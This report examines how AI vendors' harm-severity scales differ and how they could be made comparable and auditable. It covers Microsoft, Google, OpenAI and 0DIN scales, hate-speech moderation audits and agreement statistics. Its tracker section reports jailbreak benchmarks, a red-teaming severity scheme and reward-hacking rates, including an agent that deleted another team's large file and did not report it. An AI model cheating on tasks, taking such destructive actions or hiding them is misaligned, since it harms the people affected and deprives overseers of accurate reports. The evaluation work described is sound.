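# Making harm-severity scales for AI outputs comparable and auditable across vendors

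## What severity levels mean and which scales AI vendors use

A harm-severity scale is an ordered set of levels for grading how harmful an AI system's output is. The levels can be words, such as low, medium and high, or numbers, such as 0 to 7. AI vendors (the companies that build AI models or sell access to them) use these scales in content filters and safety tests, and bug-bounty programs use them to decide how much to pay outsiders who report flaws. The levels can be assigned by a human annotator, a classifier (a program trained to sort content into categories) or an LLM judge (a language model that follows written grading instructions). Each company writes its own scale, so the same word can mean different things at different companies.

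Microsoft and OpenAI appear to classify dangerous weight-loss advice differently. Microsoft, which filters the output of AI models on its Foundry cloud platform, rates instructions for "drastic and unhealthy weight loss" as Low, the mildest harmful level in its self-harm category. OpenAI's free moderation classifier for developers has a single category for self-harm instructions, which covers advice on both eating disorders and suicide. This comparison is based on the written definitions. The classifiers might behave differently on a particular text, and someone could argue that a crash diet is not an eating disorder.

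Severity labels have practical consequences. By default, Microsoft blocks content rated medium or high and allows content rated low, so the diet advice would reach the user. Microsoft also summarizes safety tests as a "defect rate", the percentage of undesired content in a system's responses, which changes depending on where the line between acceptable and undesired is drawn. Customers use safety figures to choose models, and Microsoft offers them a chart for finding the best-performing model that meets a safety threshold. A law that required companies to report "high-severity" outputs without defining the term would leave each company to use its own definition. Systems also disagree on real content. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems and found that the outcome for hate speech depends fundamentally on which one does the moderating.

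### Severity, probability, confidence and breach of policy

Severity is how bad a harm is. In ordinary risk analysis, probability is how likely the harm is to happen, but in content filtering it usually means only how likely a text is to belong to a harmful category.

Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, illustrates the difference between how likely text is to be unsafe and how severe the harm is with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader might find the second worse. The filters in the Gemini developer interface act only on probability. A "high" rating for harassment, for example, means that the text is very probably harassment, so a petty but unmistakable insult can receive it.

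Confidence is the score a classifier produces. It works as a probability only if someone has calibrated it, so that about 80 of every 100 texts with a score of 0.8 belong to the category. OpenAI's scores have ranged from 0 to 1 throughout, but whether they count as probabilities has changed. In May 2024 a respondent on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, replying to Jimstacy2 (2024) in *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, passed on the rule that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". Four months later, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced calibrated scores that represent the probability of a policy violation and promised that they would be more consistent across future models. In its current guide, OpenAI describes the scores as confidence and warns developers that rules built on them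 "may need recalibration over time".

The score does not measure severity under any of these descriptions. OpenAI gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. That score is good evidence that the frame shows violence, but a bloodless skirmish could score as high as a massacre.

Whether an output breaches policy is a yes-or-no question, separate from how severe the harm is. Advice on shoplifting falls within OpenAI's category for illicit acts, though most people would call it minor. A wrong drug dose offered in good faith could kill someone, but it fits none of the company's thirteen categories. Outsiders also can't tell from a score whether an output counts as a breach. A developer on OpenAI's forum, in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, points out that the company does not publish the score at which it flags each category, and that the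 cut-off is not 0.50.

### The request, the response and what happens afterwards

A severity level could describe a user's request, the AI's response, or the consequence in the world, and vendors do not always make clear which. For example, Microsoft's *Measure potential harms*, a training page on testing AI systems, includes a prompt that asks for an undetectable poison made from household chemicals. The request is alarming whatever the chatbot replies, and the response may be a refusal or a recipe. The consequence depends on whether the recipe works, whether the user could have found it elsewhere, and whether the user was serious, none of which a filter can observe.

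OpenAI scores the input and the output separately, though it cautions that a refusal can be flagged merely for discussing the harmful subject. Microsoft sometimes gives a request and a harmful response the same grade. Its Low level for self-harm, for example, covers both seeking and providing weight-loss instructions. The sample text for that level is a plea for advice from someone with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide. This text would probably do little harm to a reader, but the person who wrote it is in danger.

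Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines severity by the consequences "of showing the flagged content", but its level descriptions are based on features of the text, such as how much gore it contains and whether it praises an act or gives instructions for it. This is reasonable, since a rater can see those features in the text but not the consequences. However, the scale's validity then depends on how well the features track the consequences, and Microsoft offers no evidence of this alongside the levels.

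### The scales in current documents

Microsoft keeps a second severity scale for security flaws in AI systems. Google gives its cloud customers separate ratings for probability and severity, as explained in *Safety and content filters*. Mozilla runs 0DIN, a bug bounty for flaws in many companies' AI models. 0DIN's *Social Impact Score (SIS)* is a five-level scale for the harm such flaws could do. Scales made only for jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards) also appeared in 2026, including the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale.

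| Scale | Levels | What fixes a level | Published examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, content safety | 0 to 7 for text; 0, 2, 4, 6 for images; also safe, low, medium, high | A description of each level in each of four categories: hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | One sample text per level and category |
| Microsoft, AI vulnerabilities | Critical, important, moderate, low | What the attacker gains, or how sensitive the data is; ease of exploitation also counts | Sample attacks for most types of flaw; none for harmful content |
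| Google, severity | Negligible, low, medium, high, cut from a score of 0.0 to 1.0 | "Magnitude" of harm, with no description of each level | Sample scores, without the responses behind them |
| Google, probability | The same four words, cut from a separate score of 0.0 to 1.0 | Likelihood that the response belongs to a harm category | Sample scores, without the responses behind them |
| OpenAI, moderation | No severity levels; a yes/no flag and a score of 0 to 1 in thirteen categories | Category descriptions and the classifier's confidence | A few illustrations of categories and one scored image |
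| 0DIN, Social Impact Score | 1 minimal, 2 moderate, 3 significant, 4 high, 5 critical | Potential harm to society | At least one example per level |

Microsoft's 0-to-7 scale is by far the most detailed. Customers can also request a trimmed version, in which 0 and 1 become 0, 2 and 3 become 2, and so on. The four trimmed levels correspond to safe, low, medium and high. Microsoft publishes descriptions of the levels, and some of the ordering is odd. In the hate category, text that praises or protects an identity group is at level 2, one step above neutral mentions. In the self-harm category, detailed suicide instructions are at level 6 and glorification of suicide is at 7. In the violence category, direct instructions for harming particular people reach only level 5, which trims to medium. A reader therefore learns very little about which output is worse by comparing a 5 for violence with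 a 6 for self-harm, even though both scores come from the same company.

The meaning of a severity number also varies between Microsoft products. For the AI functions built into Windows, Microsoft describes level 3 and above as "high-risk for potential harm", but in the cloud service level 3 is the upper half of low. When customers test their own applications, Microsoft uses a GPT-4o model to label the outputs very low, low, medium or high, so the lowest label is "very low" rather than the filter's "safe". Microsoft also describes the filter threshold "High" as the "most restrictive setting", although it flags only the most severe content and so blocks the least. This is almost certainly a documentation error, but an administrator who trusts the description will let medium-severity content through.

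On Microsoft's vulnerability scale, an attack that feeds a model hidden instructions is critical if it exposes another user's data without the victim clicking anything, and important if the victim has to click. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so its severity ratings partly reflect likelihood. It classes reports of harmful content only as in or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". An answer that the content filter grades at 6 therefore gets no severity rating when a researcher reports it as a flaw.

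Google publishes far less about what its levels mean. Its code reference defines low severity as "Low level of harm severity" and defines the other levels the same way. The guide's explanation of the scores gives no cut-offs, but one sample output with a severity score of 0.285 is labelled low and another with 0.308 is labelled medium. The boundary therefore seems to be near 0.3, if both samples come from the same version of the filter. Google also describes the scores as rounded to one decimal place, which would make both samples 0.3 despite their different labels. Google's pages also disagree about how severity affects blocking. According to the guide, the default method uses both the probability and severity scores, but *SafetySetting*, a reference page from documentation that Google no longer updates, lists the probability score as the default.

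OpenAI has no severity levels, but some of its categories have a graver subcategory, such as threatening harassment under harassment and graphic violence under violence. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the classifier identifies each category on public test data, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scores 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for threatening harassment, and 0.841 for self-harm and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. Every subcategory scores below its parent. Rarity may explain some of the gap, because this measure tends to fall when positive examples are scarce. The lower scores still make the subcategories an awkward substitute for severity levels.

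0DIN's Social Impact Score runs from level 1 (nuisance) to level 5 (weapons of mass destruction). Its level descriptions combine harm to people with consequences for the AI company, such as damage to the provider's reputation at level 1 and a "major regulatory overhaul" at level 5. 0DIN uses a separate scale for bounties. Under terms last updated in October 2026, it generally pays up to $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. A jailbreak can start anywhere from low to high, so its starting maximum can range from $500 to $5,000. The terms contain no rule for converting a Social Impact Score into a payment level.

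### What an ordinal scale permits

Severity levels form an ordinal scale, which means they have an order but the distances between them are undefined. The step from 1 to 2 need not be the same size as the step from 6 to 7. An analyst can treat a 6 as worse than a 4, count the outputs at 4 or above, or find the median level, but averaging the levels would wrongly treat the steps as equal.

Two scales from the same vendor can rank the same outputs differently because their numbers are spaced differently. Suppose that on Microsoft's full scale, system A produces three harmful outputs at level 3, and system B produces three at levels 2, 2 and 4. A averages 3 and B averages 2.67, so A looks worse. Microsoft's trimmed scale changes A's levels to 2 and leaves B's unchanged. A now averages 2 and B still averages 2.67, so B looks worse.

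Some comparisons do survive any respacing. Let $p_k$ be the share of a system's outputs at level $k$ or above, and let $v_0 < v_1 < \dots < v_7$ be any numbers that respect the order of the levels. The average is then

$$v_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{7} (v_k - v_{k-1})\,p_k.$$

Every bracket is positive, so if one system's share is no larger than the other's at every $k$ and smaller for at least one, its average is lower under every permissible numbering. If each system has the larger share at some $k$, the ranking depends on the spacing between the numbers. This happens in the example, where A has more outputs at 3 or above and B has more at 4 or above.

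A defect rate avoids the problem by counting outputs past a single severity threshold. But a system with 5% of its outputs at level 4 can then have the same rate as one with 5% at level 7. Publishing the share of outputs at every level takes a vendor almost no extra work and lets readers apply their own threshold.

### What makes one harm worse than another

Any ordering of severity levels depends on a judgment about what counts toward severity. In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied how people make that judgment about social media content, not AI outputs. Over ten months, they interviewed 40 experts, most of them in content moderation and platform policy, and 12 ordinary users. Each participant sorted 20 categories of content, such as hate speech, animal abuse and spam, by severity and explained their choices aloud.

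Participants spoke of four types of harm: physical, emotional, relational (damage to reputation or relationships) and financial. One act can cause several of these. Sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images, can cause all four. The researchers then identified eight dimensions that raise or lower severity:

- **Perspective:** whether one considers the person who acts, the viewer or the target. Participants mostly saw the target as worst off.
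- **Intent:** 18 participants gave more weight to benign intent, mainly for mild content, and 13 put the impact first, mainly for grave harms.
- **Agency:** harm that a person chose to risk seemed less severe.
- **Experience:** the rater's own history with that kind of harm.
- **Scale:** how many people suffer, or how many attack one person.
- **Urgency:** how quickly someone has to respond.
- **Vulnerability:** harm to children ranked highest with very few exceptions.
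- **Sphere:** whether the harm happens in public or in private. Participants did not agree on which is worse.

The paper also discusses medium in full, although medium is missing from the list of eight. Twenty-seven participants rated images and video as worse than text. More surprisingly, legality did not drive severity, even for participants with legal expertise. Prevalence did not drive it either, since child exploitation is grave but much rarer than spam, which is mild.

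The experience dimension makes it hard to give severity levels fixed meanings. A former deputy sheriff ranked pornography as the most severe category. One participant ranked hard-drug sales lowest because buyers know what they are doing, while another, who belonged to groups for mothers of addicts, rated them highly severe. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) criticizes the framework, arguing that it derives harm from users' perceptions and not from observable features of the content. That criticism is fair when the task is grading AI outputs, because a rater cannot determine agency or experience from the text alone. The participants also judged category names with short examples, never real posts, and the researchers did not set out to rank or quantify particular harms. Their framework works better as a checklist of what a scale might leave out than as a scale itself.

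Some disagreements between vendors arise because their severity scales weigh different things. Microsoft's levels depend largely on intent and on how graphic a text is, while 0DIN's depend largely on how many people could be harmed, from one user up to mass casualties. For example, Microsoft places detailed suicide instructions at 6 out of 7. 0DIN's Social Impact Score has no entry for suicide, but it associates level 2 with individual harm and level 3 with small-scale health effects, so a rater could defend a 2 or a 3 out of 5. Better training for raters would not remove this difference, because neither rater would have misread the instructions.

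### Comparable and auditable

Severity ratings are comparable when the same output gets the same level whoever rates it. They are auditable when an outsider can test whether the rater gave the right level. Ratings can have one property without the other. Two vendors that license the same classifier will agree on every output, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether the classifier is right. A vendor with precise public criteria can be easy to check and still disagree with every competitor.

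In practice, comparability is a matter of degree, and researchers measure it with agreement coefficients, which correct for matches expected by chance. It also requires raters to judge the same thing. If one vendor grades a response together with its prompt and another grades the response alone, their severity levels may differ even if they use the same thresholds.

Microsoft calls for "strict criteria that can be applied to the output" in its training page, which is a sensible minimum for auditability. Its own level 5 for violence more or less meets that standard, because an outsider can check an output for direct instructions to harm particular people. Neither "significant regulatory interest", one of the potential consequences at 0DIN's level 3, nor Google's "low level of harm severity" meets it. OpenAI's category descriptions are of some use to an auditor, but without the cut-offs nobody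 outside the company can check whether a given score should have produced a flag. Microsoft's *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track* describes groups of experts who regularly audit the company's automated testing against human ratings. An outsider who wanted to repeat that check would also need the rated outputs, but the published scale supplies only one sample text per level.

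## Comparisons of vendors' systems on the same content

The most direct way to check whether two vendors' scales differ is to give both systems the same texts. Fasching and Lelkes did this for hate speech with seven systems from five companies. Two were moderation endpoints (classifiers that developers can query) from OpenAI and Mistral. Four were general-purpose language models used as judges: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Vendors have since replaced most of these models, so the study's exact numbers apply to the systems of 2024.

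The researchers built about 1.3 million sentences from templates. Of these, 958,500 were hostile and the rest were positive or neutral. Each sentence starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds a stock phrase, for example that the group is ruining the country. Most of the hostile sentences end with an incitement, which ranges from vague hostility to a call to burn down a building. The templates make it possible to compare a system's scores for two groups on sentences that differ only in the group's name. However, real hate speech is less formulaic and relies more on context and coded language.

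### How far the language models disagreed

The study's weak point was making the scores comparable. The endpoints and Perspective return scores from 0 to 1, and the endpoints' scores are confidences. The language models rated each sentence from 1 (no hate speech) to 10 (extreme hate speech). The paper converts all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 without explaining how. The interquartile ranges it reports for three of the language models are 0.111, 0.333 and 0.444. These are all multiples of one ninth, so the conversion probably turned a rating of 1 into 0 and a rating of 10 into 1.

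Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.943 on the hostile sentences and Perspective averaged 0.514. This gap is hard to interpret as a difference in severity because Mistral's score measures confidence.

The four language models can be compared more fairly because they all received the same prompt and used the same scale. Mistral Large averaged 0.797 and GPT-4o averaged 0.569. If the conversion worked as described above, those averages are about 8.2 and 6.1 out of 10, a difference of about two points. For hostile sentences about "woke people", the averages were about 7.7 and 5.2. Mistral Large often refused to rate sentences that contained slurs, so its overall average covers a somewhat different set of sentences.

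These differences are systematic. Before the main experiment, the researchers tried ten different prompts on 1,000 sentences, with ten repetitions for each model and prompt. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Each model's alpha was above 0.9 across the prompts, yet the models still disagreed substantially with each other. Each model seems to have its own stable scale, which should help with converting between scales.

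The seven systems disagreed least about a few severe slurs and much more about most other groups. The standard deviation of the seven scores exceeded 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Scores for hostile sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's endpoint to 0.943 on Mistral's, and scores for those about Christians ranged from 0.588 to 0.970.

Some of the disagreement between systems is about which text is worse, and no conversion between scales could remove it. Claude rated friendly sentences containing a racial slur, such as "All [slur] are great people", as worse than hostile sentences about "woke people". Its averages were 0.855 to 0.998 for the slur sentences and 0.538 for the hostile ones. OpenAI's endpoint ranked them the other way, with averages of 0.018 to 0.142 for the slur sentences and 0.417 for the hostile ones. OpenAI's number is a confidence, but values this low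 still mean that the classifier mostly did not count the slur sentences as hate speech. Mistral's endpoint scored praise for Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, apparently because of the group's name, while OpenAI's endpoint scored the same praise at 0.03.

The researchers also estimated the score at which each system flags a text. The endpoints appeared to use fixed cut-offs, 0.629 for Mistral and about 0.40 for OpenAI. With enough queries, an outside auditor can therefore recover at least some of the cut-offs that OpenAI does not publish.

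The language models' cut-offs varied with the subject of the sentence. Mistral Large's was around 0.4 for sentences about Christians and above 0.6 for sentences with anti-Black slurs. With the same model, a sentence about Christians rated 6 on the original scale would therefore usually be flagged, while a sentence with one of those slurs and the same rating usually would not.

### Commercial moderation services and labelled texts

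A comparison between systems can show which one is right only if it includes an outside standard. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services against texts that human annotators had already labelled as hateful or not. The services were Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderation, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. The Microsoft service is older than the filter with the 0-to-7 scale.

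The main comparison used about 105,000 texts from four public datasets, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The full audit took more than five million queries in 2024, because the researchers also tested versions of the texts with words swapped or masked. Because the services divide harmful content into different categories, the researchers chose the categories that best matched each dataset's labels and used the highest score among them.

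They then measured two things that a plain error rate mixes together. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and the figure does not depend on where anyone puts the cut-off. Accuracy, false alarms and misses all do. The results for ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written sentences with implicit hate, show why the distinction matters:

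| Service | AUC | Accuracy | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 79.2% | 70.4% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 65.0% | 62.7% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 67.0% | 59.8% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 87.2% | 70.3% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 82.9% | 61.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Perspective and Google had almost the same accuracy for different reasons. Perspective ranked hateful texts above harmless ones fairly well, but its cut-off was so high that it missed three quarters of the hateful texts. A lower cut-off would fix much of that. Google's service ranked the texts poorly, so moving its cut-off would mostly reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Perspective's problem is close to a pure scale-use difference, in which two raters see the same harm but set different cut-offs.

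The table's figure of 33.2% for the share of hateful texts that OpenAI missed looks wrong. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, OpenAI's accuracy and false-alarm rate imply a share of about 54%.

The gaps were larger for some groups. On HateXplain, a dataset of short and explicit posts, the AUC for texts about Jewish people was 93% for OpenAI and 31% for Google, so Google's service tended to score the harmless texts higher than the hateful ones. On ToxiGen, the AUC for texts about disabled people was 93% for OpenAI and 41% for Google. Google also flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Performance was best for texts about women.

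Part of the cause is that the services react to the names of groups. Scores usually rose when the researchers replaced a majority-group term with a minority term and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The average rise for "gay" was 0.24.

The audit also gives a reason to distrust accuracy figures from a vendor's own tests. Jigsaw reports AUCs of 97% to 99% for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues got 97.2% on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but 70% to 83% on the other three datasets.

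### Disagreement does not show which scale is right

If two systems give the same text different levels, at least one of them departs from any single standard, but the comparison cannot show which one. Fasching and Lelkes's only standard was their own division of the sentences into hostile, positive and neutral, so their data cannot show whether a hostile sentence about "woke people" deserves a 5 or an 8. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, they are now comparing the systems' ratings with human perceptions.

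Human labels help, but they can be disputed too. Two of the auditors reread a sample of the services' errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain. They judged 7% to 12% of the supposedly missed hate, depending on the service, not to be hateful, and 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms to be hateful. The labels were also yes-or-no, so even a perfect match with them wouldn't show whether a system can distinguish a severity of 3 from a severity of 6.

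Agreement between vendors would not prove that they are right. All five services performed poorly on implicit hate, and most gave too much weight to the names of minority groups. An auditor who used the majority verdict as the correct answer would have counted these shared mistakes as correct.

*xList-Hate* (2026), a paper on detecting hate speech, takes the disagreement among language models as a sign that they do not share "a single, stable notion" of hate speech. The models do seem to lack a single notion, but the high agreement within each model suggests that its own notion is fairly stable.

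*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either research or misuse. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, produced the questions with a US government institute. It ran more than 30 models on the benchmark and also tested how well models could assign severity scores. The models' scores matched expert judgments only weakly and varied a lot from case to case. The announcement gives no agreement coefficient, and the models graded questions rather than answers, so the result is at best suggestive about how well models grade outputs.

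### How public trackers score many vendors' models

Hate-speech comparisons test the systems that assign ratings, while public AI safety trackers apply one rating system to the outputs of many vendors' models. No vendor grades its own model, so differences between vendors' scales do not affect the ratings.

Such testing was patchy until recently. For *HELM Safety* (2024), Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for published results for 24 prominent models on five safety benchmarks. They found none for 13 of the models, including GPT-4o and all three sizes of Llama 3.1. They then ran all 24 models on all five benchmarks.

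MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the AILuminate benchmarks. An LLM judge marks each response as violating or non-violating, with no severity levels, and a model's safety score is the percentage of non-violating responses. For the draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, MLCommons tested 39 text models with 1,200 prompts across 12 hazard categories, first normally and then with jailbreaks. MLCommons calls the difference between the two scores the "Resilience Gap". With jailbreaks, 35 of the 39 models got lower grades, and the safety score fell by 19.81% on average.

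The judge in that draft had a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If the second figure means that it wrongly flags 29.7% of harmless responses, a model that gave only harmless responses would still score only about 70%. The drop under attack might still be real, since the same judge graded both conditions, but small differences between models would be hard to trust. MLCommons considers the error rates unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

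The security startup Gray Swan launched its own tracker in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, and the main metrics are again rates. For chemical and biological misuse, the score is the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. For "reward hacking", it is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Lower is better in each case:

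| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

None of these metrics includes a severity level. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using and did not report it. In a count of runs with cheating, that run counts the same as one with a trivial shortcut. The small samples also make the rates imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it hard for an outsider to regrade the failures by severity.

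Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index in the same month. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, and averages the two, giving more weight to refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score. This index has no severity levels either.

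The index controls severity crudely, through its choice of topics. It covers only harms that are almost universally condemned and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. The violations are therefore more alike in severity than those in a test that covers both insults and weapons, but they still vary, because an answer to a dangerous request can contain anything from a vague outline to complete instructions.

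*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organization FAR.AI, compares four leading models in dollars, which requires no severity scale. It reports what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Dollar costs are comparable across vendors, but they measure how easy the harm is to obtain, not how bad it is.

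### Equal violation rates, unequal harm

A violation rate has the same weakness as Microsoft's defect rate because it counts mild and serious violations equally. Suppose an auditor gives three models the same 1,000 prompts and grades the violations on a four-level scale, from a crude insult at the lowest level to working instructions for a weapon at the highest.

| Model | Violations at the lowest level | Violations at the highest level | Violation rate |
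|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| B | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| C | 0 | 20 | 2% |

A and B tie on violation rate, though B is plainly more dangerous. C has the best rate of the three, yet it gave out weapon instructions 20 times and A never did. To compare A with C, let a lowest-level violation count for $v_1$, a highest-level violation for $v_4$ and a harmless answer for 0. The totals are then $50v_1$ and $20v_4$, so C is worse whenever

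$$v_4 > 2.5\,v_1.$$

Almost everyone would agree that weapon instructions are more than two and a half times as bad as an insult. But a reader who sees only the rates of 5% and 2% cannot weigh them by severity and would choose C.

There is still a reasonable case for counting violations. A yes-or-no judgment is simpler than a choice among several severity levels, and MLCommons' judge made many mistakes even on yes-or-no judgments.

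### Scoring the request and the response separately

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes Scale AI's severity scheme for cyber misuse, which goes beyond counting. Graders give each conversation two scores. "Request posture" rates what the user asked for. Graders score it before they read the response, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious, and a harmless answer can make a malicious question look innocent. "Capability uplift" rates how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, measured by what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target.

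The two scores together determine whether a finding is P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). A working scanner for security weaknesses is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so they treat three partial answers that add up to a working tool as if the model had given the whole tool at once. They also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional security tester.

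The uplift question is a good anchor (a description that fixes what a level means) because two graders can check what is missing from a piece of code more easily than they can agree on whether it is "high" severity. The combined rating is harder to compare with other vendors' scales. The same code gets different levels depending on the request, so an auditor who has only the outputs cannot reproduce the ratings. The combined rating arguably also mixes severity with likelihood, because a named target mainly makes an attack more probable. Publishing both scores alongside the P-level would let readers separate severity from likelihood.

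In September 2026, Scale AI ran 1,849 cyber misuse prompts against six models. Its published comparison does not use the P-levels. Instead, an LLM judge counted a response as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, for an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates probably reflects a real difference in risk, but the rates don't show how many violations were critical and how many only medium.

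## How well people and models agree when they rate harm

Separating critical violations from medium ones helps readers only if raters agree on which violations are critical. Researchers test this by having several raters grade the same outputs. In recent studies of harm ratings, agreement coefficients range from about 0.3 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. They vary partly because some judgments are harder than others, and partly because studies choose different outputs and calculate agreement differently.

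### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of outputs that two raters put at the same level. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance and counts a one-level difference the same as a five-level one.

Cohen's kappa removes the credit for luck. Let $p_o$ be the observed share of matches, and $p_e$ the share expected if both raters assigned levels at random in their usual proportions. Then

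$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A negative kappa means the raters agreed less often than chance would predict. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical, and Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement and works with any number of raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same output, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole pool. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, for example, a two-level gap counts four times as much as a one-level gap. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable, according to *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017).

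Gwet's AC2 has the same form as kappa, with partial credit for near misses, but it estimates chance agreement differently:

$$p_e = \frac{T}{q(q-1)} \sum_k \pi_k (1 - \pi_k).$$

Here $q$ is the number of levels, $\pi_k$ is the average share of ratings at level $k$, and $T$ is the sum of the credits over all pairs of levels. When nearly all ratings are at one level, this estimate of chance agreement shrinks, while kappa's grows.

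The measures can give very different answers for the same ratings. Suppose rater A gives twelve outputs the levels 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, and rater B is always one level higher. The squared difference is 1 for every output, so $D_o = 1$. The 24 ratings form 276 pairs, and the squared differences of those pairs add up to 528, so $D_e = 528/276$. Therefore

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{276}{528} \approx 0.48.$$

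| Measure | Result for raters A and B |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1 |
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, no partial credit | −0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.48 |
| Gwet's AC2, squared differences | 0.64 |

A and B agree completely about which outputs are worse. They differ only in how they use the scale, with B rating each output one level higher, so subtracting one level from B's ratings would raise alpha to 1. But raters who disagree about which outputs are worse could also have an alpha of 0.48, and no such correction would help them. A study that reports alpha for a severity scale should therefore also report a rank correlation.

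### Why rare harm lowers kappa and alpha

Most outputs of a commercial model are harmless, so most ratings sit at the lowest level. This can push kappa and alpha down even when raters rarely disagree. Suppose two raters sort 1,000 outputs into harmful and harmless and disagree on 30 of them, 15 in each direction:

| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmless | 960 | 485 |
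| Both say harmful | 10 | 485 |
| The raters disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Percent agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Gwet's coefficient | 0.97 | 0.94 |

In the first column, each rater calls 2.5% of the outputs harmful. If each rater chose those outputs at random, the two would agree on 95.1% of all outputs, so they can exceed chance agreement by at most 4.9 percentage points. They exceeded it by 1.9 points, which gives a kappa of 0.38. Alpha is almost the same as kappa in a sample this large.

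The low kappa contains useful information. Of the 40 outputs in the first column that at least one rater flagged, both raters flagged only 10. Gwet's coefficient of 0.97 mostly reflects the easy harmless cases, so the 10 out of 40 is a better indication of whether the raters can identify harmful outputs.

Real data show the same effect. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers labeled each of 540,000 tweets, including for scams and adult content. Raw agreement exceeded 97% for both, but kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams. Scams were rare in the sample and, in the researchers' view, also harder to label consistently.

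When harm is rare, some researchers report percentage agreement instead of a coefficient such as alpha. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), a study of artificial counseling dialogues, reports that experts agreed on the safety of 91% of sessions. It uses a percentage because unsafe sessions were too rare for a reliable alpha. But the percentage alone can't show whether the experts agreed on any of the unsafe sessions.

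### What recent studies of harm ratings found

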